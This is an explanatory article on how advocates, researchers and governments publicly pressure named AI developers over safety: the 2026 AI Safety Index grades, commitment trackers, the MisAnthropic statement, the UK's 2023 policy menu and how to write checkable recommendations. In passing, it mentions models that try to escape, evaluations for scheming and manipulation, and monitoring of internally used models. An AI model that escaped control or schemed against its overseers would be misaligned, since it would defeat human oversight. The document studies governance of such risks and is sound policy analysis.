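# Public pressure and published recommendations aimed at individual AI developers' safety practices

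## What public pressure on individual AI developers consists of

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Advocates, researchers and governments try to change how these companies handle safety by publicly addressing them by name. They publish demands, grade the companies against each other, track each company's promises, and accuse companies of breaking them. Most of them cannot compel a company to do anything, so they rely on it caring what its staff, customers, investors and lawmakers think of it.

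The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains nearly all the elements of public pressure on individual AI developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, above all from AI, published it on 7 July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also gave each company a short list of changes to make. It told Anthropic to restore a promise to pause development that the company had dropped in February. It told OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a new model internally before, rather than after, staff use it widely. It told xAI to build a substantial safety team, having found no evidence of a meaningful one.

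### Four tools

A published recommendation, or ask, is a public statement of what one or a few named developers should do next. The instruction about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a good example because it specifies the company, the body and the change, and an outsider might later be able to find out whether the change happened. Other asks are much vaguer. The institute wants both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public-policy positions with their stated safety commitments, but it is hard to say what would count as doing so.

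A scorecard is a published comparison that gives each developer a grade or score on its safety practices. Its makers choose indicators, each a practice or outcome on which they collect evidence, and may write a rubric, which sets out what evidence earns which score. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators and leaves the weighting to its reviewers. Grades let readers compare developers, which recommendations alone do not. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Changes in rank like these make headlines in a way that a paragraph on risk thresholds does not. The Future of Life Institute openly hopes that visible, comparable practices will end up "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

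A commitment tracker is a public record that sets each promise beside the evidence that the developer kept, changed or broke it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a very simple one. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists the safety policy that each company has published, and separately names the companies that promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 but had not yet published it. In a copy of the page from November 2025, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the companies without a policy. The Index's reviewers were still asking both for a full policy the following July. METR adds that listing a policy does not mean endorsing its substance, and a company can satisfy this kind of tracker with a very weak policy.

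Accountability criticism is a public claim that a named developer has broken a duty or a promise and should answer for it. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". Its central sentence was "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories accuse the company of exploiting a reputation for safety while quietly stepping back from earlier commitments. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that at least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

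In practice the tools overlap. The Index is a scorecard, but it also includes recommendations and tracks commitments. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and they came close to accusation when they called this "moving goalposts".

### The documents and promises at issue

Much of the argument is about a small set of documents, nearly all of which the developers write themselves.

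A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies date from 2023, and the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* gives an early description of how they work. A company states in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work until better safeguards exist. The Index's reviewers complain that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. Without those, the company judges case by case whether it has reached its own limit.

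A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a developer makes without being legally required to. In July 2023, seven companies made several such commitments at the White House, including a promise to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains the text.

The pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if stated safeguards are not in place, has caused more trouble than any other promise. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained one. According to Exame, the company undertook not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without the protections the policy required, which could have meant stopping while its competitors carried on. The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. The companies that signed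 up in Seoul had similarly pledged "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which gives the full wording, lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties, and assess whether the remaining risk is below them, so a developer could fully keep this promise without ever pausing.

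A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. Outsiders rely heavily on these cards, and the Index uses them as evidence, although the developer decides what to include.

Third-party evaluation, meaning testing by an organisation other than the developer, is the obvious remedy for that dependence, but the developer controls the access it requires. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff assess safety from inside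 the developer, and it needs much more access to the developer's systems and people than pre-release testing does.

### Why the pressure falls on single companies

Many of the changes critics want are ones that a single firm can make by itself. The Index's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and only Google can settle that. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment by itself in February 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had also decided to delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

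Amodei's comment on that delay also points to the main weakness of pressuring companies one at a time. In the essay quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that gives way alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Some of the companies that weakened their pause pledges gave this kind of reason, making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Grading all companies on one scale partly addresses the problem because it applies the same demand to rivals, but it has no effect on a rival that doesn't care about its grade.

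The second reason for the approach is that the law has required little of developers. The promises of 2023 and 2024 were voluntary. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up government vetting of the most advanced models before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that participation was voluntary. The accord that leading labs signed at the White House that September was voluntary too. An Axios article that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight, on 12 September, as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Where no authority can penalise a company for dropping a promise, public attention is almost the only penalty. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed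 the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

If developers respond to profit much as other companies do, one can argue that public pressure on them is a distraction, because work on their internal policies takes effort away from legislation. The strength of this objection depends on whether the pressure ever changes anything, and on whether it helps legislation pass or substitutes for it.

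Outsiders can see mainly what the companies publish. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The largest gaps concern training data, computing resources and what happens after release. The Future of Life Institute tries to fill some of the gaps with a questionnaire, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A low score can therefore reflect either bad practice or a failure to disclose, and readers often cannot tell which. This is part of why so many recommendations ask companies to publish information.

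Government testing does not necessarily help the public here. On 9 September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president in a letter to release the framework behind the June order, which sets up a confidential process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

### Who applies the pressure, and to whom they are speaking

Much of the visible pressure comes from campaign groups, which don't claim to be neutral. Axios observed that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its worries. Some campaigners deliberately target one company. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore argues that Anthropic does the same harm as every other company trying to build superintelligence, and does further harm by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds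 it. On this view, the best-behaved lab is the right target, which is nearly the opposite of what a scorecard's ranking would suggest.

Academics sit on the Index's panel and also produce their own ratings. Evaluators such as METR are in a more delicate position because they comment on companies whose cooperation they need to test unreleased models.

Employees know things that outsiders can't. In September 2026 a researcher leaving Anthropic accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Two months later Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed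 part of that reporting.

Governments also use publicity, though they have other ways to put pressure on developers. The UK asked leading developers for their safety policies in 2023, and later told the UK Parliament that publication put each company's position on record "to enable public scrutiny". Legislators press developers through bills, which developers resist. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Regulators can also deal with a company directly. PPC Land (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model that had caused concern in Brussels and Washington since April.

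Public pressure on an AI developer is usually also aimed at investors, customers, staff or lawmakers. The timing of the MisAnthropic statement makes sense only if investors were meant to read it, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and signed it, urged prospective shareholders to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades to its business readers as a question about their suppliers' governance. Staff matter because a lab has to recruit and keep them, and the MisAnthropic signatories say that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it do that. The public record may also help lawmakers write laws. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public "judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety"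 and to support informed policy making.

### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 27 October 2023: Six companies publish their safety policies at the UK government's request.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul; others join by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
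- December 2024: The Future of Life Institute publishes the first AI Safety Index, on six companies (its own archive lists the edition under November).
- 2 August 2025: The European Union's AI Act begins to impose duties on providers of general-purpose AI models.
- 1 January 2026: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes effect.
- February 2026: Anthropic removes its unilateral pause commitment.
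- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the order on voluntary government review of models before release.
- 29 September 2026: Leading labs sign the voluntary White House Accord, under which they police themselves.
- 18 November 2026: The Center for AI Safety publishes the MisAnthropic statement.

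## How a recommendation to a named developer is written

Anyone who writes a recommendation to an AI developer has to decide six things: who should act, what they should do, how much of it counts as done, what evidence would show that, what the deadline is, and why they should do it. Published recommendations rarely include all six, and the resulting problem depends on which one is missing.

The thirty recommendations that the Future of Life Institute published with its AI Safety Index in July 2026 show, between them, most of the ways a recommendation can be incomplete. The institute told Mistral to improve its weak performance on safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests of how a model behaves. This recommendation names a company and an action but sets no standard, so a gain of one point on one test would satisfy it. It also gives no reason, and a company that doesn't know what a request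 is for may comply in a useless way, in this case by training its model to do well on those particular tests. If a recommendation doesn't say what evidence would show compliance, a company can carry it out in full without outsiders being able to tell. For roughly this reason, the institute does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since companies rarely disclose it. None of the thirty recommendations has a deadline, so a company cannot be late in carrying them out.

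A recommendation that names only the company may not make clear who should act on it, because a chief executive, a board and a safety committee have different powers. Naming no company causes more trouble, as happened with a list that the UK government drew up in 2023.

### The UK government's menu, and the review that scored it

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, five days before the summit at Bletchley Park. The request had nearly everything a recommendation needs: addressees, one action (describing their policies in nine areas), a deadline set by the summit, and evidence that anyone could look up. Donelan also gave a reason. The UK government quoted her as saying that openness would increase public trust in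 AI models and so encourage people to use them. But the request set no standard, so a company could satisfy it with a thin answer as well as with a full one.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a companion document, was the nearest thing to a standard. It described 42 practices in nine categories. The first, responsible capability scaling, covered the thresholds and pause preparations that now appear in safety frameworks. The others were model evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), reporting and information sharing, security, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, prevention of misuse, and controls on training data. Many leading companies had already made promises in six of the nine categories in July 2023.

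The document did not require any particular company to do anything. The government called it "a potential menu", said it was not suggesting or mandating any combination of policies, and left each company to decide what applied to it. The level of detail varied a lot. The government was fairly exact about outside testing, saying that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model (train it further) and test versions without safety mitigations. It also said they should have "sufficient time", but did not specify how much.

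The government advised companies to define each risk threshold through specific observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. The same test works for a recommendation's standard of completion: observers should be able to agree on whether the developer has met it. The government also cautioned that the science of evaluation was so young that no set of predefined observations was likely to detect every risk reliably. Some of what matters for safety therefore could not yet go into a checkable recommendation.

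Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, had scored six companies' policies against the 42 practices on the menu. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published their rapid review. A policy earned two points for each practice it met, one for each it possibly met and none for each it failed. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The group converted each total, out of a maximum of 84, into a percentage and then a letter grade, from an A at 90% down to an F below 50%.

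| Company | Score | Letter on the group's scale | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training data: it described its handling of user data instead |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | It had not yet published a capability-scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | For capability scaling it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | It had not yet published its capability-scaling policy |
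| Amazon | 58% | E | It did not mention model cards or commit to third-party audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights, and monitoring of misuse |

The group did not score Inflection, whose policy the UK government lists beside the other six.

The percentages are shares of the available points, not of the practices each company met, although Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices. A company that scored "maybe" on all 42 practices would get 50% without clearly meeting any of them. If each practice received a whole-number score, Anthropic's 82% could mean it clearly met only 27 of the 42, or 64%. The group based its scores on what companies had written about themselves, not on what they did.

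Some of the points the companies lost have as much to do with how the request was written as with the companies themselves. Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, answered a question about its own scaling policy by referring to OpenAI's, and a list that isn't addressed to particular companies invites that kind of answer. Anthropic seems to have thought the government was asking about user data, although the published summary of that category plainly refers to training data. Every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was worded too broadly. No company met either of two more specific practices: inviting outsiders to assess its training data, and preparing to roll back or withdraw a model quickly in a worst case.

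A low-scoring company could have replied that, by the government's own account of the document, nobody had asked it to adopt all 42 practices. But the government also published the document so that readers could compare companies' policies, and it is hard to see how they could do that without treating it as some kind of standard.

### AI Lab Watch and the case for announcing good actions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the review, launched a website called AI Lab Watch in 2024. He listed actions that frontier labs could take to reduce extreme risks, in areas such as deployment, security and internal governance, and then rated several labs on whether they took them. He chose the criteria himself, with advice from friends, and asked readers to propose better ones. He thought an outsider should ideally be able to evaluate each criterion objectively, with few judgement calls that others could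 not follow.

Readers soon pointed out that the list gave labs credit for particular measures, such as verifying customers' identities, whether or not their current models were dangerous enough to need them. Stein-Perlman agreed that a lab should also get credit if it had shown it was ready to introduce the measure and had set a threshold for doing so that was not too high. The revised criterion is fairer but harder to check, because someone has to decide what "too high" means. Much of the difficulty of writing recommendations comes from this trade-off between fairness and ease of checking.

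Stein-Perlman also argued that a lab that identifies a good action should generally announce that it is taking that action and, where relevant, demonstrate it. An announcement draws attention to the action, makes the lab more likely to follow through, lets it take credit, and helps persuade other labs to do the same. It also shifts some of the burden of evidence from outsiders to the lab. He wanted labs to keep explanations of their plans separate from binding commitments. This seems sensible, since a lab that expects critics to treat every plan as a promise will probably stop describing its plans.

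Some actions set a lab back and achieve little unless the other labs join in. For these, Stein-Perlman proposed that a lab promise to act if it gets assurance that all other frontier labs will, and explain how it could get that assurance. By mid-2026 the largest labs had made similar-sounding statements. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that all of this depended on companies in several countries stopping at once on identical, verifiable terms, and that nobody had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would adjudicate. A lab following Stein-Perlman's proposal would have to supply at least part of what is missing by saying what assurance it would accept, which outsiders would need to know to check whether it kept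 its promise.

AI Lab Watch also listed commitments that no lab had yet made. One was to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape. This has a trigger and an action, but "demonstrably" leaves open who decides, and the lab will usually hold the evidence. Another was never to use non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid people to criticise the company. That is much easier to check, because anyone who signs a contract can see whether it contains such a clause. Two years later the Index's reviewers were still criticising Meta for enforcing such an agreement.

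### The Index's recommendations to nine companies

The Index's recommendations are a by-product of its grading. Its seven reviewers received the evidence on 3 June 2026, graded each company in the domains they knew, and could add short justifications and recommendations. The Future of Life Institute then published three or four recommendations for each company. The lists do not show how many reviewers supported each item, so an item may reflect the view of one reviewer or the whole panel.

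The institute mostly asked the four highest-ranked companies to tighten rules they already had. It told all four to make the thresholds in their safety frameworks measurable. It also asked OpenAI to make its thresholds enforceable by outsiders and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. It asked Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, Google DeepMind and Meta to have their frameworks audited, and Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards on military use. The lower-ranked companies got more basic requests. Four of them had no safety framework, and the institute told them to publish one. xAI had a framework, but reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, so they asked for binding thresholds.

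Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received the same three recommendations, word for word. The wording does not fit all three companies, although sharing it might be reasonable given that they work under the same national rules and publish little. The reviewers advise each company to set up a whistleblowing policy "even absent reported incidents", but elsewhere in the same report they cite documented retaliation by Alibaba Cloud against someone who reported a sexual assault. They also advise Z.ai to move towards proactive safety research, next to a note crediting it with having done some. A company that wants to ignore a recommendation can cite errors like these.

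The individually written items have a different kind of gap. The reviewers criticised four companies for weakening their pause commitments, but the institute told only two of them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to reverse course. Other problems at OpenAI and Meta may have seemed more urgent, but a reader of their lists would not learn that the reviewers had the same complaint about them.

### One ask that outsiders can check and one they can't

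The institute told OpenAI to "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders who review whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and accept the remaining risk, and can make them without the group's participation. The board may reverse a decision. An outsider can therefore check whether OpenAI has followed the recommendation by seeing whether those sentences change in the next version of the appendix.

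OpenAI will probably publish a new version of the framework. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Six weeks after the institute published its list, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its new model Astra came close to a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's 1 September post, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version. If the override is missing from the new version, that alone won't show that the Index caused its removal.

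Even this recommendation has gaps. The group only advises, so OpenAI would first have to give it the power to make decisions before there was anything to override. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a chief executive could give the group a veto and then fill it with people who never use it. The recommendation should probably be addressed to the board, because changes to the framework go through the same process as other decisions, which gives the chief executive the final say over their own powers. A tighter recommendation would be that OpenAI not deploy a model against the group's advice unless the board approves and publishes its reasons, that the board appoint the group, and that OpenAI state with each major release what the group recommended. This last request would add little work, because OpenAI already promises to publish its reasoning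 for deployment decisions, and it would give outsiders some evidence of how the framework is applied in practice.

The institute's request to Anthropic, "Treat prevention as seriously as interpretability/detection", is much harder to check. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. The reason for the request seems to come from one reviewer, who argued at length that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention" and because it draws attention away from the circumstances in which people use a model. The worry is understandable, but Anthropic could answer that it already takes prevention seriously and point to its constitutional classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), which the Index itself mentions as a constructive attempt. Nobody could show that this answer was wrong,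 because "seriously" might refer to money, staff, results or executives' attention.

A version that outsiders could check might read: "Before releasing its next frontier model, Anthropic should publish, for each severe risk in its safety framework, which safeguards stop the harm and which only detect it. It should release the model only if, for each risk, an outside tester has found that at least one preventive safeguard meets a pass mark Anthropic published before the test."

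| Part | Override, as published | Prevention, as published | Prevention, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Action | End leadership's power to override the group | Treat prevention as seriously as detection | Publish a list of safeguards by type; submit the preventive ones to outside tests |
| Standard of completion | Implied: leadership can no longer overrule the group | None | One preventive safeguard per risk meets a pass mark published in advance |
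| Evidence | The text of the framework | None | The list and the tester's report |
| Deadline | None | None | Release of the next frontier model |
| Reason | Leadership can accept risks against expert advice | Detecting a problem does not stop it | A safeguard that only detects harm may come too late |

The rewritten version is longer and narrower, and it may not be what the reviewer meant. Anthropic could also set the pass mark too low, although readers would see where it had set it. If the complaint was about research priorities, a better request would be for Anthropic to publish the share of its safety researchers who work on prevention. That figure is easy to check, but it measures effort, and a company can raise it by relabelling projects. Authors who always choose the checkable version will increasingly ask for changes in published documents, even when a vaguer request about a larger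 problem would be more useful.

### Four choices the author has to make

Whoever writes to a developer has to decide how much to ask for at once. A long list reflects the many ways a lab can fail and protects the author against choosing the wrong item. It also lets a company do the easier items and report progress. In 2023 Anthropic came first among the six companies while missing most of one category. With a single demand, such as the one in autumn 2026 for independent evaluators inside the labs, everyone can see whether the company has agreed. But the company may concede that one point and treat the matter as closed. The Index's three or four items per company are a compromise, which would be better if the institute ranked them.

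A recommendation can ask for a minimum or an ideal. A company has no good excuse for failing to meet a minimum, such as publishing a safety framework, and lawmakers can later make it a legal duty. But leading labs meet such minimums without changing anything, and can present this as proof that they are safe. Stating an ideal shows readers what the author thinks the risk requires, but an ideal is easy to dismiss as unrealistic. Campaigners who believe that no lab can build superintelligence safely also object to minimum requests, because asking for better safeguards may suggest that the project is acceptable with those safeguards. An author can avoid some of these problems by stating both the minimum and the ideal, and marking the minimum as due now.

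Sending every lab the same request makes it easier to compare them and weakens the excuse that a rival would gain from one lab's restraint. But a common request fits badly where labs work differently. Meta's low score in 2023 came largely from security and misuse, and Meta was publishing its models' weights for anyone to download. The UK government noted that a developer that does this gives up many of the usual ways of preventing misuse. A critic of Meta would say the common list had worked as it should by exposing a risky choice, while Meta could say the list was based on a different way of releasing models. A tailored request avoids that argument and can identify the clause that needs changing, but it takes more research and can lead to the inconsistency seen in the Index's requests on pausing.

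The last choice is whether to approach the company privately before publishing. Donelan made her request a month before the companies published, which gave them time to write something and let both sides present the result as cooperation. A private approach also lets the company correct mistakes, and Alibaba Cloud could have corrected one. But Donelan was a minister with a summit to host. Advocacy groups have less to offer, and companies can ignore them, as four ignored the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. Publishing at once reaches staff, investors and journalists before a company can stall. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maker privately and set a date on which they will publish regardless. The same arrangement would suit most recommendations to AI developers.

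### Whether outsiders know enough to set priorities

Developers can object that outsiders who have never seen a lab's unreleased models, security systems or staffing plans may ask for something the lab already does, or push it to move engineers away from more important work. The UK government conceded part of this in 2023 when it wrote that companies would be best placed to judge which practices applied to them. The Future of Life Institute concedes more by acknowledging that it cannot verify companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are true.

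The lack of information also affects which companies get which requests. The institute asked OpenAI to assess internal use earlier because OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and none received that request, though some may do the same or worse. If this happens often, companies will learn that they get criticized for being open about their practices.

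The objection is strong against requests that set technical priorities, such as the one about prevention and detection, but much weaker against requests about who decides and what the company publishes. Without inside knowledge, anyone can read in OpenAI's framework that the chief executive has the final say, or see that Mistral has no framework. Knowing more also doesn't make a company a neutral judge. The UK government pointed out that risk thresholds often concern harms that a developer imposes on the rest of society, and suggested that companies consult outsiders, including governments, when setting those thresholds.

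When outsiders can't tell what is best, they can ask the company to either act or publish its reasons for not acting. The UK's corporate governance code for listed companies has long worked on a similar principle, "comply or explain". A company with a good reason can easily meet the request, and if the published reason is bad, the company's own staff can read it and have the inside knowledge to judge it.

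## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

For the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute chose the companies and indicators and collected the evidence. Seven outside reviewers then used that evidence to assign letter grades. The institute published its evidence sheets with the grades, so readers can check much of the work.

### Companies and indicators

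To choose companies, the institute started from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It wanted companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so earlier and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which helps explain why Mistral appears for the first time in this edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained research.

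The 37 indicators fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for people who find flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Four collections of safety benchmarks, removable safeguards, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
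| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks, monitoring of models used internally, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, warnings about extreme risk, lobbying |

The institute carried over 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could compare the two editions. It added two indicators under current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. The four indicators on safety frameworks follow a scheme by SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates those frameworks, and part of the evidence on safety research comes from AI Lab Watch, another rater. The Index is therefore not fully independent of the other ratings that people might use to check it.

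### The evidence

Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews, testimony, benchmark results and press reports. They preferred companies' own documents to secondary reporting, but used investigative journalism for practices companies had not disclosed. On 20 April they also emailed each company a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies, the terms on which outsiders test models, and internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

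The staff arranged all this in grading sheets, which fill about 85 pages of the report. The sheet for each indicator gives a definition, a reason for including it, any relevant law, and the evidence on each company. The evidence on a single company sometimes covers different models. For xAI, it covers Grok 4.1 on dangerous capabilities, Grok 4.2 on privacy, and Grok 4.3 on benchmarks.

Some mistakes are to be expected with this much material. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of zero on a test of social bias, but the average given for the model, 0.87, matches the average of the other four tests alone. With the zero included, it would be 0.70. The zero may come from a failed test run, which would justify leaving it out, but there is no note explaining this to the reviewers. The entry on Alibaba Cloud's incidents contains a detailed survey answer about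 emergency drills and withdrawing a model quickly, although Alibaba Cloud never returned the survey. The answer probably belongs to Z.ai, whose incident response the institute praises elsewhere.

### One indicator, from evidence to judgement

One of the six risk assessment indicators, "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing", covers whether outsiders could test a model before its public release and how independently they worked. Independence includes the testers' affiliation, their freedom to choose methods, their access, and their freedom to publish. The sheet cites the EU's code of practice, which normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. The institute told reviewers to treat such laws and codes as background, not as a marking scheme.

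This is the evidence the reviewers received, shortened, with the grade that each company then got for the whole domain.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Terms | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The UK's AI Security Institute | Pre-release versions, including the model's reasoning; testers may publish after company review | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, individual attackers | Up to three weeks; versions trained without refusals; OpenAI must approve publication of pre-release results | C+ |
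| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Up to three weeks; safety filters off; the company published its own summary | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, among them Apollo Research, Scale AI and Deloitte | Versions trained without refusals; no details on testers' financial independence | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | None given | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, by its own account | None | F |
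| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public mention | None given | F |

Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade for all six indicators in the domain, so none graded this indicator by itself. They were guided by a short scale. An A requires "comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" with independent review. The descriptions of the next three grades include limited external review for a B, little external input for a C, and no external review for a D. An F means no credible assessment.

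Meta named more outside testers than any other company but got a D+, which is closest to the scale's description of no external review. The reviewers may have discounted some of those testers because part of their work was advice on threat models, or they may have marked Meta down on other indicators. The published findings include the criticism that Meta did not test whether its model can manipulate people. Anthropic named only one outside tester and got a C+, the same grade as OpenAI. One reviewer criticized Anthropic's "minimal external footprint", while another praised its tests for scheming and for autonomous research. The index shows the evidence and the grades, but not how much this indicator counted towards each grade.

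Two of the other five indicators did little to distinguish the companies, because none of the nine had published an independent review of its safety evaluations or run a human uplift trial on the model under review. A human uplift trial tests whether a model makes people better at causing harm.

The institute also wrote that only OpenAI had disclosed how the timing of its outside testing related to internal use, but its own sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use. Z.ai said in the survey that it had commissioned no outside tests and got the same F as three companies that made no public mention of any, so answering brought it no visible benefit in this domain.

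### From letters to scores

The reviewers were volunteers. David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng are professors. Robert Trager directs a research programme on AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

The institute converted the letter grades into numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and zero for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

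| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
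| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
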